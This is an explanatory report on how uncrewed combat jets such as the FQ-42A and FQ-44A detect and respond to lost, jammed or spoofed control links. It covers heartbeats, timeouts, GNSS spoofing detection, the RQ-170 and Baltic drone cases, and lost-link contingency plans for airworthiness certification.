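# Certifying What Uncrewed Combat Jets Do When Their Control Links Fail

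## Uncrewed combat jets, their control links and airworthiness certification

An uncrewed combat jet is a jet aircraft that carries sensors or weapons into combat with nobody on board. A controller elsewhere gives it orders over the command link, a radio connection that also carries the aircraft's status reports back. The link can fail because a part burns out, a mountain blocks the signal or an enemy interferes. Engineers call it lost link when the controller can no longer reliably command or monitor the aircraft. The aircraft is still flying, perhaps with a missile aboard, so its designers must give it contingency behaviour, which is what it does by itself after a specified failure. Before the aircraft may fly at all, it needs airworthiness certification, which is an authority's finding that the risk of flying it is acceptable. The authority has to consider the contingency behaviour when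 it judges that risk.

The US Air Force calls its newest uncrewed combat jets collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA. They fly with crewed fighters and are meant to extend the fighters' reach, awareness and survivability, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Their expected missions include reconnaissance, strike, electronic warfare and acting as decoys, as reported in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). The Air Force describes them as semi-autonomous, meaning that a human gives the orders and software works out how to fly the aircraft.

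### The FQ-42A and FQ-44A

Two uncrewed combat jets are in production, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced their names, Vengeance and Fury, in September 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). The makers say the FQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the FQ-44A that October, according to *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026). Production contracts followed in June 2026. Many reports still write YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The "Y" marks a prototype, and dropping it signals permission to build production aircraft, according to *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (Forecast International, 2026).

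The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September 2026 it set a target of at least 500 by 2032, which Trevithick (2026) called a step up from its recent plans in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. That month it also took delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*).

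The flight tests have moved quickly, though a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026. That same month, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit finished an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California, an early attempt to let operators work out tactics for themselves (U.S. Air Force, *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise*, 2026). In July, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, for the first time. The missile was inert and the target digital, an Air Force spokesperson said (Air Force Times, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). Stassis's *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026) reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had fired the same type of missile at a digital target from its internal weapons bay, a first for a CCA.

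Two tests in October 2026 bear more directly on control. Both types had flown beside crewed fighters over the summer, but the fighters were not controlling them. Early in October, an F-22 pilot controlled a single YFQ-44A by giving it what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives". The aircraft's own software carried these out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). On 26 October, two FQ-44As flew in formation over the Nevada Test and Training Range and performed coordinated air-combat manoeuvres. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reported that the Air Force announced the flight on 9 November. The aircraft used Shield AI's Hivemind software and tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation,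 demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

Nearly all of this information comes from the buyer and the makers, and it mostly concerns successful flights on closed ranges. They have published little about what either type does when its link fails, so outsiders have to infer much of this from older drones and general standards.

### Links and controllers

A command link consists of an uplink, which carries orders to the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries reports from it. Either can fail without the other. If the downlink fails, orders may still arrive, but the controller cannot see whether the aircraft has carried them out. The controller can still monitor the aircraft if only the uplink fails, but cannot send it orders.

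The simplest link is line-of-sight: one radio talks directly to another, with no hill or curve of the Earth in between. A standard approximation for its greatest range in kilometres is

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. For an antenna on a 10-metre mast and an aircraft at 10,000 metres, that gives about 425 km. If the aircraft descends to 300 metres to hide from radar, the figure drops to about 84 km. Two aircraft that are both at 10,000 metres can reach each other at up to about 820 km, which is one reason to put the controller in the air. These are limits set by geometry alone. Weak transmitters, terrain and interference shorten them.

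A satellite link reaches beyond the horizon by relaying signals through orbit. Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, stay over one spot on the equator, but a signal relayed through them takes roughly a quarter of a second each way between controller and aircraft. Satellites in low orbit cut the delay to a small fraction of that, but the network must keep handing the connection from one moving satellite to the next. In May 2026 General Atomics described a test of a low-orbit link with its MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that the Air Force has used as a stand-in for CCAs. A pilot in a parked F-35 used a tablet to send orders through a satellite to the airborne MQ-20, which sent back its location, altitude and velocity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*.

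The controller can be on the ground or in another aircraft. The Aviationist reported that an operator at a ground station commanded a YFQ-42A for more than four hours in a February 2026 test. F-22 pilots will be the first to control CCAs from the air, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026), and the Air Force is also considering the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX for the role. With the right radio and training, the crew of a tanker or surveillance aircraft could in principle do the same. Control may also pass from one person to another during a flight. This complicates the idea of a lost link, because an uncrewed aircraft may lose contact with the fighter leading it and still be within reach of a ground station.

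None of these people flies the aircraft with a control stick. In another February 2026 test, an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements (The Aviationist, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*, 2026). Orders like these can be minutes apart, so losing the link for a few seconds does not make the aircraft crash, and in a quiet stretch of flight nobody might notice. During a longer break, no one can change the aircraft's task, call it home or see what it is doing.

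### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

The software on board has two parts. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps the aircraft flying safely. Mission autonomy chooses tactics and manoeuvres, and may include machine learning. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, is a government-owned standard that separates mission software from the airframe, so that the Air Force can put one company's program on another company's aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents this chiefly as a way to avoid dependence on a single vendor. The separation has worked in flight. The YFQ-42A flew with mission software from Collins Aerospace, while General Atomics used separate flight autonomy software to show automatic take-offs and landings. A YFQ-44A has also switched between two mission programs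 in mid-air, Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). Flight autonomy probably kept the aircraft steady during the change. It is also the obvious place to put the response to a lost link, because it stays with the aircraft when the mission software changes. This is an inference from the design, as the Air Force has not specified in its public statements on A-GRA which part takes charge when the link fails.

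### Why a dead radio matters less in a crewed fighter

Crewed aircraft lose their radios too, and pilots have long had set procedures for it. In US civil airspace, the pilot sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft to radar, to a code meaning radio failure. The pilot then lands as soon as practicable in clear weather, or keeps to the last assigned route in cloud so that air traffic controllers can predict the aircraft's path and move others out of its way.

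The procedure is short because it leaves so much to the pilot, who can see a thunderstorm across the planned route, notice another aircraft, follow an interceptor's wing signals, or find a runway by eye when the navigation display is wrong. In combat, the pilot still knows the orders and the rules for using weapons, and can decide not to shoot. Losing the radio in combat is still dangerous, because the pilot may miss an order to turn back or friendly air defences may mistake the silent aircraft for an enemy.

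When an uncrewed jet loses its control link, its operator can no longer make judgements for it. Designers have to foresee the situations it might face and settle its responses in advance, and those responses have to be acceptable over a town as well as over a test range. Some of what the military used to ensure by training and examining pilots therefore becomes a property of the aircraft that somebody has to specify and check.

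### What an airworthiness authority decides

An airworthiness authority decides only whether an aircraft can fly at acceptable risk in a stated configuration and for a stated use. The US Air Force makes this decision for its own aircraft. The civil regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, does not certify them, but it manages the civil airspace they may need to cross. Because an uncrewed jet has nobody on board, the risk falls mainly on people on the ground and in other aircraft. For each aircraft type, the authority and the developer agree on a certification basis, which lists the criteria the aircraft must meet, the standards that apply and the methods of proof.

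"Stated configuration" includes software, which complicates certification in the CCA programme. The Air Force has six companies under contract for mission autonomy and may license software from any of them at any time over six years. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are competing in two six-month phases, and the Air Force intends to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A finding about an aircraft running one company's program does not automatically hold for the same aircraft running another's. Either the authority examines each new program, or the developer shows that the rest of the aircraft stays safe whatever commands the mission software sends.

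Other people handle the questions outside airworthiness, and the preparation for the July missile shot gives some idea of the division. The test team first flew the YFQ-44A with inert weapons attached to check its handling, which is an airworthiness question because a missile changes an aircraft's weight, balance and drag. The team then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and confirmed in simulation that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. This was mostly weapons integration, which has its own safety reviews. The Air Force also stressed in its summary of the shot that humans kept oversight of weapon release. Policy determines how much oversight is required, and US policy on autonomy in weapons has a separate approval process.

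An aircraft needs operational approval as well as an airworthiness certificate. Commanders decide whether to send it to a given place, under which rules and with which crews. An airworthy aircraft can still lack permission to fire. It can also be tactically useless, because the certificate covers the danger of flying it, not its chances of winning a fight.

### Four different failures

"Losing the link" is a loose phrase for several conditions, which leave the aircraft with different information. The examples in this table are illustrative.

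| Condition | Example | Do genuine orders arrive? | Does the aircraft have its true position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken link | The aircraft's radio burns out | No | Yes |
| Jammed link | An enemy transmitter floods the link's frequencies with noise | Few or none | Yes |
| False commands | An attacker sends a forged order to turn west, and the aircraft accepts it | Perhaps, alongside forged ones | Yes |
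| False navigation signals | Fake satellite signals shift the calculated position by 5 km | Yes | No |

Jamming drowns a signal in noise, and the jammer often has the advantage of being closer to the receiver. Suppose a controller is 200 km from the aircraft and a jammer is only 20 km away, with equal power and similar antennas. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the noise reaching the aircraft is 100 times stronger than the controller's signal. Military radios can resist this, for example by hopping between frequencies and using antennas that favour one direction. A jammer mainly blocks the uplink when it is close to the aircraft and the downlink when it is close to the controller.

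False commands and false navigation signals are both forms of spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the aircraft accepts as real. Spoofing is harder to deal with because it can happen without any loss of signal. An aircraft receiving well-formed but forged commands may have no reason to start its contingency behaviour. False navigation signals can mislead the controller even when the command link is working perfectly, because the downlink reports the aircraft's calculated position, including the error.

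An enemy able to do one of these things can probably do two at once. Jamming the link while faking the satellite navigation signals would be a sensible attack, because an aircraft that has lost its link typically follows a stored route home and needs to know its position to do so.

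## How an aircraft decides that its link is lost, jammed or false

An aircraft's computer can infer that the command link has failed only from the absence of messages, but a gap means little when orders can be minutes apart. Designers therefore make both ends of the link send short messages, often called heartbeats, at a fixed rate, even when there is nothing to report. A heartbeat might contain just a serial number, the time and a few status codes.

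A gap in the controller's heartbeats points to trouble on the uplink. The downlink is harder to check from the aircraft, because a transmitter works the same whether or not anyone receives its signal. One remedy is for each side to include in its heartbeat the serial number of the last heartbeat it received. If the controller's heartbeats keep arriving but the serial number they return stops rising, the aircraft's reports have stopped getting through.

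The receiver also gives some clue to why the link was lost. Strong radio energy with no readable messages suggests jamming, while a weak signal suggests distance, terrain or a broken part. The clue can mislead, since friendly radios cause interference too.

### Which messages count

Only a genuine message should restart the aircraft's timer. Otherwise meaningless or forged traffic could hide the loss of the real controller. The usual test is a message authentication code, which relies on a secret key that the controller and the aircraft share. The sender's computer calculates a short tag from the message and the key, and sends the tag with the message. The aircraft's computer repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key can only guess, and a guess at a 64-bit tag succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts.

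A recording of a genuine order would still carry a valid authentication tag, but serial numbers and time stamps let the aircraft reject any message older than the last one it accepted.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has set standards for the command links of remotely piloted civil aircraft in *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), which became applicable on 26 November 2026. The standards require time stamps for managing the order of messages, and a link that lets the aircraft establish at any time that an authorised station is controlling it, but they leave the method to designers. They do not bind military aircraft, but they are a clear public account of how such a link should behave.

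Authentication proves only that the sender has the key, so someone who stole the key or captured a control station would pass the check. It also does not stop jamming. If noise damages a message, the message fails the check and the computer counts it as missing.

### From an interruption to a lost link

Two published standards define the moment of loss slightly differently. ASTM's *Design of the Command and Control System for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (F3002, 2022) defines lost link as the pilot losing positive control because a necessary control or monitoring link is degraded, lost or interrupted. Positive control means that a commanded change in flight path produces the expected manoeuvre within an expected time. A failed downlink can therefore count as lost link even if the aircraft is still receiving commands. The standard defines the link timeout as the time between validation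 of the loss and the start of the lost-link procedure.

ASTM wrote F3002 for drones of up to 25 kg, unless a national authority decides otherwise, so for a combat jet it is useful only as a source of definitions. Its timeout starts only after the system has confirmed that the link is lost. The calculations below instead count from the last valid message, which is simpler.

ICAO describes three states. In the nominal state, the pilot can actively manage the flight. An interruption puts the system into a "decision state" and starts a timer. If the link recovers in time, the system returns to the nominal state; otherwise, it enters the lost-link state and the aircraft begins its lost-link plan, which stores the route, timers and landing or crash sites. The pilot can also declare the link lost.

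Under these rules, a link counts as interrupted if messages stop, arrive too late or contain too many errors. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties* (Pang, Kendall and Clarke, 2025) describes a simulation of an F-16 that a remote pilot steers through a series of waypoints. At certain delays the aircraft circled a waypoint endlessly, even though the link never dropped out. A slightly shorter or longer delay could stop the circling. A collaborative combat aircraft should be less sensitive to delay, because its own software does the steering.

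ICAO's definitions do not depend on the cause of the interruption. A jammed link and a burnt-out radio lead to the same state after the same wait, and the probable cause matters only for the log. This is sensible, because the aircraft often cannot distinguish between the two and the controller cannot control it in either case.

Combat aircraft with several possible controllers also need a rule for when to switch between them. ICAO treats all the radio paths between one control station and the aircraft as a single link, so the link is lost only when every path fails. Passing control to a different station is a separate procedure, and the new station must first confirm that its own link is good enough. An uncrewed jet that has lost contact with the fighter controlling it might accept a ground station at once, or it might wait for the fighter to come back. The US Air Force has not published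 its rule for this.

### Choosing the timeout

A short timeout causes false alarms, in which the aircraft abandons its task over a gap that would soon have closed, while a long one leaves it flying on old orders that nobody can correct. The makers of the FQ-42A and FQ-44A have not published their timeouts, so the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose the controller's radio sends r messages an hour, each message fails to arrive with probability p, and the computer declares lost link after N misses in a row. Suppose also that each miss is independent of the others. A false alarm then requires one message that arrives, with probability 1 − p, followed by N that do not, with probability pᴺ. This gives

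false alarms per hour ≈ r(1 − p)pᴺ

At ten messages a second, r is 36,000. With N = 10 and p = 0.2, the formula gives about 0.003 false alarms an hour, or one in roughly 340 flying hours. If half the messages go missing, it gives about 18 an hour, which would make the aircraft useless. Raising N to 30 cuts that rate to about 0.00002 an hour, but the aircraft must then wait three seconds instead of one. A jet flying at 250 m/s covers 750 m in that time, rather than 250 m.

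The longer wait helps less than it appears to, because real losses are rarely independent. When an aircraft banks, its wing or fuselage may block the antenna for as long as the turn lasts. A hill blocks the signal until the aircraft has passed it, and a jammer may transmit for minutes. In each case, if one message is lost, the next probably will be too. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) warns that interference and changes in radio propagation can interrupt a link for long enough to trigger the lost-link state.

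Pang and colleagues represent this by switching the simulated link between "on" and "off" periods of random length. If the link drops out k times an hour, for an average of τ seconds, a timeout of T seconds gives

false alarms per hour ≈ k × e^(−T/τ)

If an aircraft blocks its own antenna ten times an hour, for an average of two seconds each time, its link still works more than 99% of the time. But a one-second timeout would produce about six false alarms an hour.

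| Timeout | Distance flown at 250 m/s | False alarms per hour, independent losses, p = 0.2 | Independent losses, p = 0.5 | Ten dropouts an hour averaging 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 250 m | 0.003 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 s | 750 m | Practically none | 0.00002 | 2 |
| 10 s | 2.5 km | Practically none | Practically none | 0.07 |
| 16 s | 4 km | Practically none | Practically none | 0.003 |

This aircraft needs a timeout of about 16 seconds to get back to 0.003 false alarms an hour. A second antenna on the other side of the fuselage might well be better, since it shortens the dropouts themselves. Designers can also vary the timeout by phase of flight, with a few seconds near an airfield and much longer over an empty sea. ICAO requires the timeout to suit the airspace. Deliberate jamming can outlast any of these timeouts, in which case a long one only delays the declaration that the link is lost.

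### Taking control back

An aircraft still in ICAO's decision state may go back to normal control by itself. Once it has entered the lost-link state, ICAO requires the remote pilot to act before normal control resumes, even if the signal has returned. By then the aircraft may have turned for home or changed height, and the pilot's last information about it is out of date. An order that made sense two minutes earlier could now send it into other traffic.

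Before the pilot acts, a careful design would require authenticated messages to flow in both directions for some time, perhaps ten seconds, so that a marginal link does not make the aircraft switch back and forth between its plan and its pilot. It would also require the aircraft to report its position and which part of the plan it is carrying out, and to discard any orders that queued up during the break.

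### Checking the navigation

Authentication protects orders sent over the command link, but a false satellite-navigation signal doesn't arrive over that link. To detect one, the aircraft has to compare its satellite position with information from another source.

An aircraft's inertial sensors are the obvious choice for tracking its position without radio signals. They measure acceleration and rotation, and the computer adds up the measurements to work out how far the aircraft has moved from a known starting point. Radio signals can't jam this process, but small errors accumulate. A constant error b in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of about ½bt² after time t. An error of 0.001 m/s², roughly a ten-thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of about 180 m after ten minutes. In normal flight, the computer uses satellite fixes to remove such errors and recalibrate the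 sensors.

Before using each fix, the computer predicts it from the inertial data. Engineers call the difference between fix and prediction the innovation, γ. One common test divides each innovation by its normal spread, σ, then squares the results and adds them up over the last N fixes:

q = Σ(γₖ/σₖ)²

If all is well, q averages about N. A much larger value suggests that the satellite data are false, and the computer can stop using them. Setting the alarm threshold involves the same kind of compromise as setting the link timeout. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of research on phones and similar devices, notes that innovations also grow when satellite signals are weak or bounce off obstacles.

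A sudden false jump of several hundred metres is easy to spot, because no aircraft can move like that. Slow drift is much harder to spot because it resembles the ordinary inertial error that satellite fixes are supposed to correct, so the computer may adjust good inertial data to match false fixes. The predicted position then drifts with the false signal, and the innovations (the differences between measurements and predictions) stay small. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) warns that an inertial system fed false positions accumulates errors and loses its integrity.

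*Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) tested a commercial navigation unit made by Honeywell in simulated straight and level flights at 380 places in the northern hemisphere. The unit's spoofing monitor reliably detected false position jumps of 0.3 nautical miles, about 560 m. For a steady false velocity, the offset had to be about 50 m/s to support a claim of 99% success in a five-minute attack. At that rate, the false position would be 15 km out by the end of the attack. Against gradual false acceleration, the monitor succeeded in 93% of trials, short of the 99% target. The tests involved no hard manoeuvring, so a combat jet's results could differ in either direction.

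Research monitors often look far more sensitive. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) reports that an older method took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 m/s, by which time the error had reached 75 m. Quartararo and Langel report detection after only tens of metres of error, using tactical and aviation-grade sensors. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) found that, in simulations of small drones, a monitor detected a drift of 1 cm/s in all ten runs but a drift of 0.5 cm/s in only one.

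These figures can't be used to rank the monitors, because the monitors use different sensors and allow different false-alarm rates. The drone monitor's threshold allowed an alarm in 5% of runs without an attack, which would be a nuisance in service. A drift of 0.5 cm/s produces an error of 18 m after an hour, too little to matter on a route home. The worrying errors start slowly enough to pass the test and then grow to kilometres before the aircraft lands.

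A receiver can also check satellites against one another. It needs four to work out its three coordinates and its clock error, so any extra satellites provide spare measurements. EE World says it needs at least five satellites to detect a faulty measurement and six to exclude it. This works well when one satellite is faulty, but *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* points out that it can fail against spoofing, because a set of false signals may agree perfectly with each other.

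Antennas that can tell which direction signals come from help detect false satellite signals, because genuine ones come from all over the sky while those from a single ground transmitter share one direction. Military receivers can also use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to forge, though an enemy can still jam them. The US defence information centre DSIAC (2020) warns that there are "no silver bullets" and recommends combining several techniques.

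An aircraft can use terrain to check its position without satellites. A radar altimeter measures the height above the ground, and the computer compares the pattern of hills and valleys below with a stored map. This works poorly over the sea or a flat plain, and the altimeter's transmissions may help an enemy find the aircraft. When jamming blocks satellite signals, a navigation system can switch to inertial or terrain navigation, according to *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025).

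### Losing the link and the true position together

Suppose an aircraft has lost its link while false satellite signals put its calculated position 5 km east of the true one. Its calculated position could stay exactly on the return route while the aircraft flies 5 km west of it, perhaps across a border or over a town. A controller with a working link could notice the mismatch on radar and order the aircraft to ignore the satellites, but without the link, only the aircraft's own checks can catch the error.

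If an aircraft switches to inertial navigation as soon as its link fails, a 200 km flight home at 250 m/s takes a little over 13 minutes, and the sensor error in the earlier example would grow to about 320 m in that time. That is accurate enough to reach the area of an airfield, but not to land on the runway. If false satellite signals began before the link failed, the inertial system may already have absorbed their error, which would then remain for the rest of the flight. A second inertial calculation that never takes satellite corrections can help, because the computer can compare the two, but it becomes less accurate the longer the flight lasts.

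Satellite navigation supplies the accurate time that time stamps and many frequency-hopping radios rely on, so false navigation signals can also disrupt the control link. If they shift the aircraft's clock, genuine orders may look stale and the computer may reject them. A good onboard clock reduces this risk.

A safety analysis can easily underestimate how often link loss and false navigation happen together. Suppose engineers expect link loss on one flight in 100 and false navigation on one in 1,000. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on one flight in 100,000. But if an enemy always caused both at once, they would coincide on one flight in 1,000, a hundred times more often.

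### The RQ-170 and the drones over the Baltic states

In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170, a stealthy US surveillance drone, about 225 km inside its border with Afghanistan. The Iranian government said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the aircraft and landed it. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that the team had jammed the control links, which made the drone fall back on its autopilot, and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan.

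The drone that Iran displayed was largely intact, which fits a controlled landing. US officials acknowledged that operators had lost control of the aircraft but did not accept Iran's explanation. Some said it had broken into three pieces that Iran reassembled for display. American engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors, so false GPS signals alone should not have been enough to capture it. That objection is weaker if the inertial system took GPS corrections, but no public flight data show how Iran captured the aircraft.

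Spoofing was possible at the time. In early university laboratory tests described in GPS World, no civil GPS receiver resisted a moderately sophisticated attack. *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, a 2016 review by Psiaki and Humphreys, still found no spoofing defences in commercial receivers. Both results are only weak evidence about a military drone with different equipment.

More recently, Ukrainian drones heading for targets in Russia have repeatedly strayed into NATO countries in the Baltic region. Lithuania says Russia is steering them there with false GPS signals. It counted 36 spoofing transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, according to Livingstone (2026) in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*. A Ukrainian official made the same accusation, according to Höller (2026) in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*,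 which covers a 7 May strike in Latvia. The Russian government denies electronic interference, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026).

On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia. The drone was probably Ukrainian, and Russia was heavily spoofing and jamming GPS at the time, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). On the night before 11 November, at least four more drones entered Baltic airspace, and one of the resulting warnings covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

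The case for spoofing is stronger for the region as a whole than for any single drone. Estonia's defence minister has counted 39 drone entries into the country's airspace and six drones that fell on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He listed human or technical errors in setting the routes, electronic interference and physical damage from Russian air defences as possible causes. A drone that reached Estonia on 11 November had no confirmed explanation.

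Line of sight also limits how far any one transmitter can reach. Lithuania's communications regulator told Reuters that Russia could falsify GPS signals up to 450 km from Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic coast. By the line-of-sight formula, a transmitter on a 50-metre mast reaches that far only if the receiver is at about 10,400 m or higher. For a drone at 300 m, the limit is about 100 km. If spoofing diverted low-flying drones over Estonia, it therefore probably came from somewhere closer than Kaliningrad or took effect earlier in the flight. An uncrewed jet cruising at 10,000 m would be exposed to many distant transmitters that could not reach those drones.

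## What the aircraft does after it declares the link lost

Engineers usually lay out an aircraft's response to a lost link as a state machine, which is a list of states, such as holding or landing, and the conditions for moving between them. The aircraft is in exactly one state at a time and leaves it only when one of those conditions is met. Because the list is finite, an examiner can check what happens next from each state.

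The makers of the FQ-42A and FQ-44A have not published their lost-link logic. The illustrative version below combines steps from civil guidance and accounts of older drones, and its times are assumptions.

| State | Entry condition | Timer | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait: keep to the current route | The computer declares the link lost | 4 minutes | Timer ends: try to regain the signal |
| Regain signal: climb, or turn to unblock an antenna | The wait has ended and there is fuel to spare | 3 minutes | Timer ends: stored route |
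| Stored route: fly home through planned waypoints | The aircraft has not regained the signal, or has only enough fuel left for the trip home | A latest arrival time for each waypoint | Holding point reached: hold. Base out of reach: divert |
| Hold: circle at a planned point within radio range of the base | The aircraft reaches the holding point | 20 minutes | Timer ends, or fuel runs down to the landing minimum: land |
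| Land | The hold has ended and the navigation checks agree | 10 minutes, enough for a second attempt | Aircraft stops on the runway, or both attempts fail: divert |
| Divert: fly to another airfield | The base is out of reach or the aircraft cannot land there | Set by the remaining fuel | Airfield reached: land |

If no airfield is within reach either, the last resort is a deliberate crash at a site chosen beforehand. If the link comes back in any of these states, the aircraft carries on with its plan until the pilot acts to take control, as ICAO's standards require.

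*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, describes the usual civil sequence. The aircraft sets its transponder to code 7400, which tells air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. It generally keeps to its route for a set time, mainly so that controllers can clear a path, before it diverts, holds or carries on to its destination. The paper also summarises a 2020 ICAO working paper that allows up to 30 seconds before the aircraft declares the link lost when it is within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of its departure or arrival airport, and up to four minutes elsewhere. Four minutes is a very long link timeout by the standards of the earlier calculations. It is tolerable for a cargo aircraft on an approved route, but much less so for a jet heading towards enemy missiles.

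Climbing helps if a hill or the horizon is blocking the signal. It doesn't help if the radio has burnt out, and it exposes the aircraft to more enemy radars and jammers. A designer might therefore have the aircraft skip the climb when strong noise suggests jamming.

### How much fuel the plan needs

A plan is useful only if the aircraft has the fuel to finish it. Take an illustrative jet that is 900 km from base, cruises at 800 km/h and burns 600 kg of fuel an hour, whether cruising or holding. The plan includes a 20-minute hold on the way home and a reserve of 150 kg:

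- flight home: 900 ÷ 800 × 600 = 675 kg
- hold: 20 ÷ 60 × 600 = 200 kg
- reserve: 150 kg
- total when the aircraft turns home: 1,025 kg

For any distance d in kilometres and any hold of h minutes, the requirement in kilograms is

fuel needed = 0.75d + 10h + 150

Suppose the jet flew straight out from base and has exactly 1,025 kg of fuel left at 900 km. It set out with 1,700 kg, ignoring the extra fuel for take-off and climb. It would burn 0.75 kg flying each further kilometre out and another 0.75 kg flying it back. An extra minute of holding burns 10 kg, so it brings the last safe turning point about 6.7 km closer to base.

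| Planned hold | Fuel needed to turn home from 900 km | Last safe turning point with 1,700 kg at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 825 kg | 1,033 km |
| 10 minutes | 925 kg | 967 km |
| 20 minutes | 1,025 kg | 900 km |
| 30 minutes | 1,125 kg | 833 km |
| 60 minutes | 1,425 kg | 633 km |

Waiting uses more fuel than holding if the aircraft is still flying away from base. In four minutes it covers 53 km and burns 40 kg, then needs another 40 kg to fly the same distance back. That is as much fuel as eight minutes of holding. A jet that loses its link at 900 km with exactly 1,025 kg therefore can't wait the four minutes given in the table without shortening its hold. A steady headwind of 100 km/h raises the fuel for the flight home from 675 kg to 771 kg, and the increase uses nearly half of the fuel set aside for the hold.

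In this simple model, a hold uses the same amount of fuel wherever the jet circles, but it is more useful close to base. Even at 10,000 m, the jet can receive a direct signal from a 10-metre mast at its base only within 425 km. From 900 km out, it would have to fly towards base for 36 minutes to get within range. If it circled at 900 km, it could regain contact only through a satellite, another aircraft or a closer ground station.

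### When the lost link is not the only problem

An engine failure or an empty tank will bring an aircraft down, but a lost link will not. This suggests that the aircraft should deal with engine trouble first, then low fuel, then doubt about navigation, and the lost link last.

Existing practice supports at least part of this order. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively simulated procedures drawn from military documents, including an MQ-9 drone flight manual, and from interviews with drone pilots. After a lost link, the simulated aircraft waited one or eight minutes before turning back. After a sudden drop in oil pressure, it headed for an emergency landing site at once. If the engine stops altogether, the aircraft has even less choice. A jet at 10,000 m that glides 10 km for each kilometre of height it loses can reach sites within about 100 km, and that range shrinks as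 it descends.

An aircraft that is low on fuel first shortens its hold, and changes its destination only if that does not save enough. If the jet in the example turns home from 900 km away with 900 kg of fuel instead of 1,025 kg, it can still arrive with its reserve intact by cutting the hold to seven and a half minutes. With 800 kg, it is 25 kg short even without a hold, so it must either divert to an airfield no more than 867 km away or use some of its reserve.

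An uncertain position rules out some destinations but doesn't reduce how long the aircraft can fly. If the satellite and inertial positions disagree, the computer might stop using the satellites and choose a route well clear of borders and towns. It should attempt a runway landing only if another source, such as a radio beacon at the airfield, confirms the position. An aircraft that is also low on fuel needs the nearest site it can use safely despite the position error, and there may not be one.

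Rules that each make sense alone can conflict. Suppose low fuel sends the aircraft to a nearby airfield, the navigation rule rules out landing there and sends it to a holding point, and the fuel rule then sends it back to the airfield. The aircraft could repeat this loop until it runs out of fuel. One way to prevent this is to forbid a return to any earlier state once fuel is low, so that every change brings the aircraft closer to the ground.

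### What air traffic controllers need

A combat jet may share airspace with airliners when it leaves and returns. Air traffic controllers can't give instructions to an aircraft with no link, so they need to know where it will go in order to move other aircraft out of its way.

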